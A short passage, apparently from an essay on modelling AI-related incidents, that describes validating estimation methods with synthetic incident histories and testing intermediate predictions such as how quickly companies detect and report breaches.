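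Some of these methods can be used for AI without data from a catastrophe. Modellers can generate artificial incident histories with a known response, as Osi and Ghaffarzadegan did, and check whether the estimation method recovers that response from a record as short as the real one. They can also test predictions about intermediate steps, as Moore and colleagues did with opinion and carbon prices. For AI, these include predictions of how long companies take to detect a breach and how many report it before the deadline.
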